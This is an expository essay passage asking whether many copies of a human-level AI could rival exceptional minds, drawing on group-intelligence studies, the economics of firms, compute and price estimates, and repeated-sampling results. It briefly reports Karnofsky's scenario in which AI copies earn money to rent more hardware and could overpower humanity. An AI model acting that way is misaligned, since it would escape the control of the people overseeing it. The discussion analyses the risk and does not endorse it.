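Evidence from modern economies also suggests that people invent more when they have more contact with others. According to Henrich and Muthukrishna, patents per person in American counties doubled in the two decades after a railway arrived, although railways also brought money and customers. After the United States restricted immigration from southern and eastern Europe in 1924, patenting by native-born Americans fell by 62% in the fields where eastern Europeans had been active. The native-born inventors had lost colleagues, though they were as intelligent as before.

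### Do groups have an intelligence of their own?

A group's results might depend mainly on how intelligent its members are, or on how they work together. In 2010 the psychologist Anita Woolley and her colleagues gave 192 small groups a mixture of tasks, such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and planning a shopping trip. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, as people do on the parts of an IQ test. A single factor, which Woolley called collective intelligence, accounted for about 43% of the variation. It correlated only weakly (0.15) with the members' average IQ. Groups scored higher when members spoke for similar amounts of time and were good at judging emotions from photographs of eyes.

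Woolley's team has repeated the result many times. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 of the team's studies, covering 1,356 groups, and found that how members collaborated predicted collective intelligence better than their individual skill did. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* (2014) found the result even in groups that communicated only by text.

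Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, found that every attempt by Woolley and her co-authors to reproduce the collective intelligence factor had succeeded, while every independent attempt had wholly or partly failed. Across the available studies, performance on a separate task had a correlation of 0.26 with collective intelligence and 0.06 with average IQ. But the IQ figure rests on five samples, and earlier meta-analyses of group performance had put it at 0.28. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, then tested 29 groups of students and found two factors instead of one. In a newer analysis of the same 1,356 groups, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, themselves favour three factors under a general one.

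The eyes test is another weak point. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025) notes that most people score near the top and that the test partly measures vocabulary.

Nobody has shown that teamwork matters more than members' ability. The experiments also provide little evidence about large organisations, because the groups had two to six members and worked together for an hour or two, with no time to specialise or build up knowledge. Because the studies compare groups with one another, even a perfect replication wouldn't show that a group can do something its best member can't.

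### A nation's skills and a worker's pay

The economists Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann found that, among 50 countries between 1960 and 2000, economies grew about two percentage points a year faster where school test scores were one standard deviation higher. Over 40 years, that would make a country about 2.2 times as rich as it would otherwise have been. The gain for an individual is far smaller. In a study of 23 countries that they wrote with two colleagues, workers who scored one standard deviation higher in numeracy earned about 18% more.

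One explanation for the difference is that skilled people make others more productive. They invent things that everyone uses, train their colleagues and run better public services, and their pay reflects only part of this benefit. If so, a skilled population is worth much more than the sum of its members' advantages in the labour market. The other explanation is that well-governed countries have both good schools and fast growth. Hanushek and Woessmann's estimate shrinks when they account for property rights and openness to trade, though a substantial effect remains. The size of the spillover is uncertain because there are only 50 countries to compare.

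The result concerns countries where the average person is more skilled. It does not directly apply to adding median-level AGIs to a workforce, which would increase the number of workers without raising their average ability.

### Where the advantage comes from

Adam Smith's pin factory, described in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), is the standard example of the division of labour. Ten workers who split the job into about 18 steps made some 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. Smith thought an untrained person working alone couldn't make 20 a day. Each worker became quick at one or two steps, and nobody lost time changing tools.

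Specialisation can make complex work possible, not just faster. Suppose designing an aircraft requires twelve kinds of expertise, each of which takes ten years to acquire. One person would need 120 years of training before starting, so she could never design the aircraft alone, however clever she was. Twelve people, each learning one field, could be ready in ten years.

Dividing a job also protects what is already finished. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon illustrated this in 1962 with two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and it falls to pieces if he puts it down. Hora makes stable units of ten parts, joins ten units into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch. Suppose the telephone has a 1% chance of interrupting either man each time he adds a part. Hora finishes a unit on 90% of his attempts (0.99¹⁰),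 while Tempus finishes a watch on about one attempt in 23,000 (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). On average Tempus needs about 2,000 times as many steps per watch (Simon's rougher estimate was 4,000). Organisations gain in the same way when one department can fail or start again without ruining the work of the others.

Stored knowledge saves people from repeating the work of earlier generations. Henrich and Muthukrishna point out that people may have invented the wheel only once, and that some societies had no exact numbers above three. A child who has learned fractions at school can solve problems that the cleverest adults in those societies could not have solved, even if she could never have invented fractions herself.

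Groups can also catch mistakes that individuals miss. If each reader of an engineering plan has a 30% chance of spotting a fatal error, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five independent readers will spot it (1 − 0.7⁵). The readers have to be independent because five engineers who share the same wrong assumption are no better than one at spotting an error that follows from it.

### Why human organisations stop growing

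Despite the power of groups, even Walmart, one of the largest employers, has only about 2.1 million workers, fewer than one in a thousand of the world's labour force. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase explained why companies exist and why they stop growing. Buying everything on the market is expensive because someone has to find suppliers, compare prices and negotiate each contract. A company avoids these costs by giving orders to employees. But as it grows, its managers have more to organise and make more mistakes. It stops growing when organising one more task internally would cost as much as buying the result from someone else.

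Organisations spend part of their effort on internal communication. Fred Brooks managed the development of a huge operating system at IBM, and in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) he concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Experienced staff must stop work to train the newcomers, and the number of pairs who may need to talk grows much faster than the team. Ten people form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. If everyone had to spend 1% of their time on each colleague, output would peak at about 50 people, who would do the work of 25. A team of 101 would spend all its time communicating and produce nothing.

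Companies avoid the need for everyone to talk to everyone else by having people report to managers. But information then has to pass through more people. If every manager has ten subordinates, four layers of reporting are enough for about 11,000 people. If 90% of what matters is passed on at each step up, only 66% reaches the top. Some of the loss is deliberate, because people are often reluctant to give their boss bad news.

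Simon observed in 1971 that plentiful information makes attention scarce, because everything that arrives takes up somebody's time. An executive can read only so many reports a day, whether the company has a hundred employees or a million. The economist Glen Weyl describes a partial remedy in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025). Under the Japanese system of Kaizen, or continuous improvement, factory workers received selected information about the whole production process and used it to improve their own step. Nobody can teach every worker everything about a car, so managers have to guess which facts will matter.

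The members of an organisation also want different things. In a company where 1,000 people share the profits equally, an employee whose extra effort earns the company $1,000 receives $1 of it, so she may reasonably go home early. Managers can watch her, but they have their own interests, so someone has to watch them too.

Even perfect communication can harm a group if it makes everyone settle on the same idea too early. More than a third of the cars made in the United States in 1900 were electric. Henrich and Muthukrishna say that electric cars almost disappeared from American roads for a century after Henry Ford's Model T beat them on price and range in 1908. They cite experiments in which groups divided into partly separate teams did better than groups where everyone could see everything.

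The maximum size these limits allow can change. Coase expected the telephone and the telegraph to make larger companies possible, because they made it cheaper to manage people far away. Whether organisations made of AI could grow even larger depends on which of these costs they would avoid.

### How far the argument applies to AI

The most obvious reply to Grace is that an AI trained on human writing, unlike Alice, starts with much of the knowledge that took people thousands of years to collect. Grace largely accepts this, and her best guess is that AI systems would be better than people at both absorbing that knowledge and coordinating. We can therefore learn little from her Stone Age comparison about an AI that has read most of the internet.

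Not all knowledge is written down, though. A factory's design includes solutions that its engineers found and its present owner couldn't explain. Henrich and Muthukrishna cite research by Hidalgo, Hausmann and colleagues suggesting that countries struggle to enter a new industry unless they already have related ones, because some skills pass only from person to person through practice. An AI could pick up some of these skills if people let it work alongside them. Even a complete library gives it no advantage over an organisation whose members can use the same library. The AI would still be one Bob, though a well-read one, and Grace's main claim is that one Bob adds very little.

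Grace argues that the usual argument for AI catastrophe, if sound, would seem to apply to corporations too. They can do far more than any individual and pursue goals that differ somewhat from humanity's, yet people have kept them more or less under control. Nate Soares, then head of MIRI, replied in a short comment that "humans can't stack into superintelligent corps", and that if they could, it would be important to give those corporations the right values. Weyl disagrees with Soares's premise and holds that corporations, democracies and religions have been superintelligent all along.

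The disagreement is partly about the word "superintelligence". If it means doing what no individual can, a company that builds jet engines has it. Under Genewein and colleagues' definition, such a company is closer to the standard that a superintelligence has to beat. But the disagreement is also substantive. Soares points out that a company can combine thousands of insights, but each insight still has to occur to somebody, and one person has to grasp the whole of any problem that can't be split up. The record of corporations is therefore poor evidence about a machine that can think of things no person could, but better evidence about a machine at the level of an ordinary person, which would have much the same limit.

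Soares also cited ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins in every living cell, as evidence that "cognition-bound superpowers exist". Ribosomes show that machinery far beyond present engineering is physically possible, and Soares argues that people can't build it because they don't understand how to design it. But the example doesn't show how much of that understanding a mind could reach by thought alone, without a research field's years of experiments.

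In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes a collective superintelligence, made up of many lesser minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system, from a quality superintelligence, a single mind that is at least as fast as a human's and vastly smarter. He expects the collective kind to do best on problems that divide easily into parts, and thinks some problems may be beyond it however many members it has. Grace makes a strong case against the idea that one human-level machine would have the power of a quality superintelligence, but gives no reason to doubt that many such machines, if well organised, could form a collective one. Bostrom suggests that humanity is already approaching collective superintelligence by Stone Age standards, with brains no larger than Alice's.

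## What would a human-level machine have that a person lacks?

The size a collective of human-level machines could reach depends on what each new member requires. A human worker needs about twenty years of upbringing and schooling, whereas a new instance of an AI model needs only a computer to run on once the model has been trained. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds over biological ones, all of which grow as computers improve. A machine could have all six without being cleverer than an ordinary person.

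### Copying, speed and memory

A human-level machine's most important advantage over a person would probably be that it could be copied exactly, along with everything it remembers. A law firm that wants a second partner with thirty years' experience has to hire one away from a rival. If the partner were a program, the firm could make a hundred copies by the afternoon. It could run ten thousand in a busy week and pause most of them afterwards without losing anything. It could also move them to newer computers, so they would not age with their hardware.

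Copying also spreads the cost of training. If a model costs $1 billion to train, that is $100 million per copy if its owner runs ten copies, and $100 per copy if its owner runs ten million. Training nurses offers no comparable saving, because the millionth nurse takes as long to train as the first.

Digital minds can also be fast. Current models can take in several books in seconds, and better chips speed up their reasoning. An owner can also run several lines of reasoning at once, though each extra one tends to help less. Digital minds don't sleep or take weekends off, either. A full-time employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so a single copy of a model running nonstop at human speed would do the work of about 4.2 people.

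People can keep only a few things in mind at once. A language model's context window is all the text it can take into account at one time, and some models on sale in 2026 have windows of a million tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and a million of them make about 750,000 English words, the length of several long novels. An auditor of ordinary intelligence who could keep every page of a company's accounts in mind would catch contradictions that a cleverer colleague missed.

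Finally, copies of a model can share what they learn. A surgeon who learns from a mistake can describe it to her colleagues, who will remember some of what she said. Identical models can combine the changes that training makes to each of them, so every copy benefits from what the others learned. Genewein and colleagues add that a record of someone else's decisions isn't always enough to learn from, because that person may have known something the record leaves out. Shared learning also requires a system that can learn on the job, and Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing new long-term memories.

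Digital minds may also have drawbacks. Genewein and colleagues mention that analogue computation could in principle use less energy. They also cite an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that people form deep, compact ideas about the world because they communicate so slowly. Machines that can exchange everything they know might never need such ideas. They seem to learn some of them from human writing, but nobody knows whether they learn enough.

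### Karnofsky's calculation

In a 2022 essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky estimated how many copies of a human-level AI could run. He imagined that the first such AI would arrive around 2036 as a single system able to do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer. He took his figures from "biological anchors", a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that estimates how much computing transformative AI would need by comparing it with living brains.

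Karnofsky assumed that training the system would take 10³⁰ operations (single additions or multiplications) and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing that trained the system could then run it for

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

or about 300 million years. The builder could therefore run some 300 million copies for a year each. That would be more than 1,000 times the number of people who worked for Google at the time, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. If the copies worked around the clock at human speed, they would do about 1.4 billion worker-years of work, where a worker-year is what one full-time person does in a year of 250 eight-hour days.

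Karnofsky thought this was only a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to run on less of it. He also argued that they could overpower humanity. He used a running cost that was a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, but a training cost that was ten times what she expected to be available in 2036.

The calculation also assumes that the builder still has the chips when training ends. A company that owned them could start running copies the next day, but one that had rented them would have to pay for the same amount of computing again.

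### The same calculation with present figures

No training run has come near 10³⁰ operations. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's use of computing, the first model to pass 10²⁶ was Grok-3, which the company xAI released in February 2025. Suppose a company reused that much computing to run a model with 10¹¹ active parameters. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the active ones are those the model uses for each token. Each requires about one multiplication and one addition, so a token costs 2 × 10¹¹ operations, and the company could process

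10²⁶ ÷ (2 × 10¹¹) = 5 × 10¹⁴ tokens

If an instance needs a million tokens to do what a person does in a working day, a worker-year takes 250 million tokens. The company then gets two million worker-years, about what Walmart's whole staff does in a year. That is about 700 times fewer worker-years than in Karnofsky's scenario. The training run is 10,000 times smaller, but each worker needs about 14 times fewer operations, which partly offsets the difference.

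None of these inputs is certain. The table changes one at a time, and then all three together.

| Assumption | Less favourable | Worker-years | More favourable | Worker-years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operations in training | 10²⁵ | 200,000 | 10²⁷ | 20 million |
| Active parameters | 300 billion | 670,000 | 32 billion | 6.3 million |
| Tokens per working day | 8 million | 250,000 | 240,000 | 8.3 million |
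| All three | | 8,300 | | 260 million |

The values for parameters and tokens come from Epoch AI, which guesses that GPT-5 has at most 300 billion active parameters, while Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that anyone can download, has 32 billion. The lower token figure is roughly what a person would produce by thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours. The higher figure is based on GPT-5's use of between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that took people an hour.

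The assumptions are linked, because companies use larger training runs partly to make larger models. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule of thumb that the number of parameters grows with the square root of the computing used in training. A run 100 times as large would then produce a model ten times as large, and its owner could run ten times as many copies rather than 100. At Karnofsky's 10³⁰ operations, the company in the example would get 200 million worker-years.

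Reading can reduce the total much further. AI agents that write software typically read about 25 tokens for every one they write. If each instance wrote a million tokens a day and also had to process 25 new tokens for each one, two million worker-years would shrink to 77,000. In practice the reduction is smaller, because the computer can store the results of earlier reading and reuse them.

### Published estimates of AI workforces

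Forecasters usually estimate the number of "digital workers" from the chips that companies have or will have. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI was generating about 19 trillion tokens a day. Dividing that by 240,000 tokens per human working day gives about 80 million digital workers, while dividing by the number of tokens GPT-5 actually uses on software tasks gives between 2.4 million and 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two methods into a median of 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by a rough estimate of the human brain's, as some earlier studies did, gives only about 100,000.

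These workers could do only the tasks that AI could already do, so OpenAI could not have replaced seven million employees.

Modern AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and its supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory shipped industry-wide through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million instances of the most capable models at once. Li and Bye (2026) calculate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that these instances, running nonstop, would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion instances of a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which would work as many hours as 8 billion people. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

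Li and Bye estimate capacity, and customers may not want that much. If only a fifth of the computing served paying customers at present prices, AI companies would earn between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year. Even if their revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. So either prices will have to fall or much of the capacity will go unused.

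### Amodei's country of geniuses

Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses" consists of millions of AI instances with exceptional ability, working at 10 to 100 times human speed. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he adds that each instance could do anything a person can do through a computer, and could work alone on a task for days or weeks. The hardware that trained the model could run them all, working separately or together. To convey the danger, he asks readers to imagine 50 million such geniuses appearing around 2027.

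A median-level AGI would not be a genius, but it could run in many copies, each working faster than a person. Five million copies running around the clock at ten times human speed would do as many hours of human work as 210 million full-time employees, and at 100 times human speed as many as 2.1 billion.

It is less clear whether a machine would work that fast. Thinking at 380 words a minute comes to about eight tokens a second. In May 2026 several leading models wrote 30 to 60 tokens a second for each user, roughly four to seven times that rate. But a model may need far more tokens than a person would. At 35 tokens a second, GPT-5 would take between 48 minutes and eight hours to write, one after another, the tokens it used on a software task that takes a programmer an hour. So a single instance of GPT-5 might have been no faster than a programmer, although many instances could have divided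 up a larger project.

Running more instances of a model can also make each one slower, because they share the same chips. To write a token, a computer must move the model's parameters from memory to the processors, and it can do this once for a whole batch of users. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates that, for fairly short requests to Kimi K2.6, a rack of 72 advanced chips reaches its maximum output at about 870 simultaneous users. Beyond that, adding users only slows everyone down. The owner can then double the number of instances or their speed, but not both. A forecast that multiplies the largest possible number of instances by the highest possible speed therefore overestimates what the chips can produce.

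AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a widely read scenario about the near future, predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6% of its computing power to run about a million AI copies at 50 times human thinking speed. But it expects those copies to be superintelligent rather than human-level, and its figures depend on large efficiency gains that the scenario assumes AI research will have produced by then.

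### Limits on numbers and speed

A large working memory takes up a lot of hardware. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's newest generation of chips could together produce 20 billion tokens a second from Kimi K2.6 at the end of 2025 if each request came with 8,000 tokens of text, but only 500 million if each came with 128,000. At a million tokens per working day, that is enough for 1.7 billion workers in the first case and 43 million in the second. Agents on long projects need the longer texts, so the chips can run the fewest instances of the kind that most resembles an employee.

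The capacity to run AI is growing quickly, but demand may be growing faster. Epoch AI estimated that the number of tokens the world's chips could produce, for a fixed model, was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) later found faster growth in the capacity to run agents. One company can grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the chips. OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so it could have grown at most tenfold this way before having to wait for manufacturers to make more chips.

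Electricity also limits how many digital workers could run. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's computers drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years earlier. If the chips behind the estimate of seven million digital workers used power at the same rate as OpenAI's, each worker would have needed about 77 watts, close to what a human body uses at rest. A billion of them would need 77 gigawatts, about 40 times OpenAI's total.

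Faster thinking does little to speed up work that is mostly waiting. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, two at a desk and eight in laboratories and clinical trials. Researchers who thought 100 times faster would finish in just over eight years. Amodei accepts that the response time of the physical world, or of other software, may slow his AI instances. A larger workforce could test more drugs at once, but each patient would take as long as before to recover. Software projects and mathematics involve much less waiting and could speed up far more.

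Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. When an accountant misreads a tax rule, her own clients suffer, but when a model misreads it, every copy may give the same wrong advice on the same day. Statisticians can express the loss as a number. If *n* advisers are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*, then the average of their estimates is as good as the average of

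n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, a million copies are worth two independent advisers, and with a correlation of 0.1 they are worth ten. This matters for forecasts and safety checks, where the point of asking many advisers is to get different opinions. It matters less for a million separate tax returns. Owners can reduce the correlation by training copies differently or by using models from several companies, and once they find a mistake they can correct it in every copy at once. Whether the copies would also cooperate well is a separate question.

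### The falling price of a fixed ability

The main reason to doubt that an AI worker would be cheap is that newer models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. Larger models also cost more per token. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the most capable models rose 3- to 18-fold a year. In one extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles.

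The price of any fixed level of performance has fallen sharply. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for tests of science, mathematics and programming, it fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025, with better algorithms accounting for about 3-fold. Customers who always want the best model still pay more every year, but the falling price matters more for a median-level AGI because its level of ability stays the same.

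*The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, 2026) found an even faster decline. Since 2023, the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI, had fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In one example, repeated in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026), o3 scored 75% on a set of doctoral-level science questions in January 2025 for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question, more than 700 times less. That drop is far larger than typical, since a 13-fold annual fall comes to only 47-fold over 18 months.

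Estimates based on the whole market show much slower price declines. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compared models' list prices with their estimated capability and found that the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, though the price did not fall in the last seven of those months. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) used a similar method but gave more weight to heavily used models, and found a fall of 71% a year.

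In both studies, nearly all of the price decline came from new models, while the prices of existing models barely changed. An employer who switches to the cheapest adequate model every few months will therefore save far more than one who keeps the same model.

Benchmarks may also overstate how capable the cheap models are. Zhu found signs in six of nine benchmarks that some models might have seen the questions during training. A model that has seen the questions can match an older model's score without being as good at the work. Zhu could not establish that the price per completed task had fallen, but had data on only 14 of the 87 models that defined Emberson and Roodman's trend, too few to test their result.

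Genewein and colleagues estimate more cautiously that the cost of computing falls about 4-fold a year, which they get by multiplying a 1.5-fold yearly improvement in hardware by a 3-fold improvement in algorithms and rounding down. If spending on hardware also grew 2.5-fold a year, they calculate, total capacity would grow about 10-fold a year, and after a decade the world could run ten billion instances for every one it runs today. Spending cannot grow that fast for a decade without extraordinary economic growth, because from a few hundred billion dollars a year it would exceed the world's present output in six or seven years.

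The fall in cost doesn't depend on ever larger budgets in the same way. If the first machine to match an average office worker cost $10 billion a year to run, and that cost fell 4-fold a year, the same work would cost about $38,000 a year after nine years. At Emberson and Roodman's rate, it would cost $27,000 after five.

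## Can many average minds replace one exceptional mind?

If the price of AI labour keeps falling, an employer may one day be able to run thousands of average AI workers for the salary of one exceptional person. Whether they could do that person's job depends on how their separate efforts combine into a result. The psychologist Ivan Steiner classified group tasks on this basis in a 1972 book.

In an additive task, such as picking fruit, the result is the sum of what everyone does, so enough average pickers will match a champion. A disjunctive task needs only one success. For example, a team looking for the fault in a computer program succeeds as soon as one member finds it and the others accept that she is right. A conjunctive task fails if anyone fails, as when climbers share a rope. They can't move faster than the slowest climber, and adding more average climbers doesn't help.

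Many jobs mix disjunctive and conjunctive tasks. When engineers design a bridge, the search for a good design is disjunctive, but the load calculations are conjunctive, because one wrong figure can bring the bridge down.

### How many attempts replace one expert?

Suppose that one success is enough, that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and that the attempts are independent. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

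1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of solving it and 458 give 99%. An expert who solves the problem half the time therefore matches 69 people who each have a 1% chance. If each person's chance is one in a million, matching her takes about 693,000 people. Almost no employer could hire that many, though an AI company might be able to run that many copies of a model. More attempts don't help if each one has no chance of success.

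A small chance of success is hard to distinguish from no chance. If each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts will all fail 37% of the time.

Average workers are at a much greater disadvantage when a job has many steps. Someone who gets each step right 90% of the time will complete 20 steps without a mistake only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), compared with 82% for someone who gets each step right 99% of the time. The table shows how many independent attempts at the whole job the less reliable worker needs to have the same chance of at least one faultless result.

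| Steps in the job | Success at 90% per step | Success at 99% per step | Attempts needed to catch up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 6 |
| 20 | 12% | 82% | 14 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% | 180 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | about 17,000 |

The better worker is only 10% more likely to get any one step right, but in a job of 100 steps it would take about 17,000 of the others to match her.

Error-prone workers can still finish a long job if they can check each step, and redo it if it's wrong, before starting the next. If each attempt at a step succeeds 90% of the time, a step takes 1.11 attempts on average, so a 100-step job takes about 111. Hora, the watchmaker in Herbert Simon's parable, benefited from building his watches in stable units for much the same reason. When he was interrupted, he lost only the unit he was working on.

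### What crowds of people have managed

In chess, one bad move can lose the game. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played an online game against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries, who voted on each of their moves. He won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put as much effort into any other game.

The crowd played far better than its average member could have. But strong young players were advising it, and for much of the game it followed the recommendations of Irina Krush, a 15-year-old who was already one of the best women players in the United States. So the game shows that many ordinary players can recognise good analysis, but not that they could have produced it themselves.

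A similar dispute concerns science. The Ortega hypothesis, named after the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, holds that science advances mainly through the small contributions of many average scientists. The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested it in 1972 using physicists' citations, and found that even minor papers drew mostly on the work of a small elite. Later citation studies have mostly agreed. But citations leave out most of the technicians, instrument makers and routine measurements that a discovery depends on, and famous scientists may receive credit that others deserve. The studies give good reason to think that a few people supply most of the influential ideas, but not that those people could have succeeded without the others.

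Groups can also beat their best member. In 1989 Larry Michaelsen and his colleagues had students take course exams alone and then again in groups, and 215 of 222 groups outscored their best individual. A group can do this without answering any question that all its members got wrong alone. If Ann knows the answers to questions 1 to 7 and Bo knows 4 to 10, each scores seven alone, and together they can score ten, but ten copies of Ann would still score seven because they all know the same answers.

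Hong and Page (2004) tried to prove this advantage of variety mathematically in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. In their model, each problem-solver improves a solution until he gets stuck, and then a colleague takes over. A randomly chosen team did better than a team of the best individuals. Page said in the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* (2004) that this was because the best problem-solvers tend to think alike.

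In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson called the argument "fundamentally flawed" and an example of the misuse of mathematics. The theorem's result depends largely on its assumptions. It assumes that wherever one member gets stuck, somebody in the pool can find an improvement, so a large enough random team is bound to include the right people. It also lets the pool grow until the "best" team consists of copies of a single problem-solver, who all get stuck in the same place. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, repeated the simulations and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models can't show when. The theorem is therefore poor evidence about hiring people, but its losing team resembles the thousands of copies a company might run of its best AI model.

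### Why a thousand copies are not a thousand people

When a thousand people attempt a problem, one of them may know a trick that the others don't. Copies of a model, however, all have the same knowledge. Their answers differ because a language model generates each word partly at random, but this randomness doesn't give any copy more knowledge than the rest.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, measured this on 500 competition mathematics problems that a small model had attempted 256 times each. The attempts on any given problem were statistically independent, but they all had the same biases because they came from the same model. If a model has no chance of solving a problem, running more copies of it doesn't help.

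This is also why the formula for repeated attempts gives far too high a figure when *p* is a model's average score. Suppose a model solves half of a set of problems on its first try. Ten tries will solve 99.9% of them if it has a 50% chance on every problem, but only 50% if it always solves one half and never the other. Bay and Yearick prove that uneven difficulty always lowers the result, and real problems vary widely in difficulty.

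Using different models instead of copies of one should help, but different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

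AI models also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in typical human crowds. By the formula for correlated advisers, an unlimited number of such models would be equivalent to 1.3 independent forecasters, and an unlimited human crowd to between three and ten.

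Averaging doesn't remove an error that everyone shares. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates, like guessing how many piano tuners work in Chicago. On three of four question sets, averaging the estimates of 14 or 15 models barely reduced their typical bias. If the models' biases had been independent, it would have fallen nearly fourfold.

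Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems. Chen's statistical model, which used the correlations between pairs of models, had predicted 2.3%. The result is based on only 17 problems, so the exact figure is uncertain. Combining models rarely beat using the best one alone, and the gains came from combining models that failed on different questions rather than from adding more models.

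### Repeated attempts with a checker

Despite these limits, repeated attempts can achieve a great deal when there is a reliable way to check the answers. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave now-outdated models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem. One model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software faults with a single attempt at each and 56% with 250, as judged by the projects' own automated tests. The best system of the time fixed 43% with a single attempt. Five attempts by the weaker model also fixed more faults than one attempt by OpenAI's GPT-4o, for less than a third of the price.

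In the same study, eight models from the Pythia family solved none of a set of competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts each, so their *p* was effectively zero.

Newer models show similar gains on harder work. *CAM-Bench* (2026) tests applied mathematics with Lean, a computer language that lets software check every step of a proof. Claude Sonnet 4.6 proved 5.1% of the statements on the first attempt and 19.3% within 32 attempts. On later attempts it was repairing its earlier ones, which should be easier than starting afresh. Even so, it proved far less than the 80% or more expected from 32 independent attempts with a 5.1% chance on every statement.

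An AI that solves few of the problems it tries can still be valuable if its owner doesn't mind which ones it solves. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia worked through 700 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and solved four open ones by itself. A mathematician with that success rate would have a frustrating career, but Aletheia can go on to the next problem. In August 2026, OpenAI released results from its model Astra on ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. It included Lean proofs for all ten, so nobody had to rely on the model's own judgement.

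Few checkers are as strict as Lean. Suppose 2% of a model's attempts are right, and another 1% are wrong but pass the checker anyway. Then one accepted answer in three is wrong, however many attempts the model makes. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) took short programs that had passed a standard set of tests and ran them through a stricter set. Programs by weaker models failed more often, and some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

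More attempts can even do harm, because the problems that take many attempts are often the ones where a wrong answer is most likely to be accepted. When Stroebl and colleagues accounted for the harm of accepting a faulty program, the best number of attempts was often below ten. For a weak model it could be zero, if the harm from a hidden bug outweighed the benefit of a working program.

### Repeated attempts without a checker

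Without a checker, the usual method is to take the most common answer. Brown and colleagues tried this on competition mathematics. When they increased the number of attempts per problem from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But the share that the system got right rose from 40.5% to only 41.4% at best, whether it chose answers by voting or with a second model that scored them.

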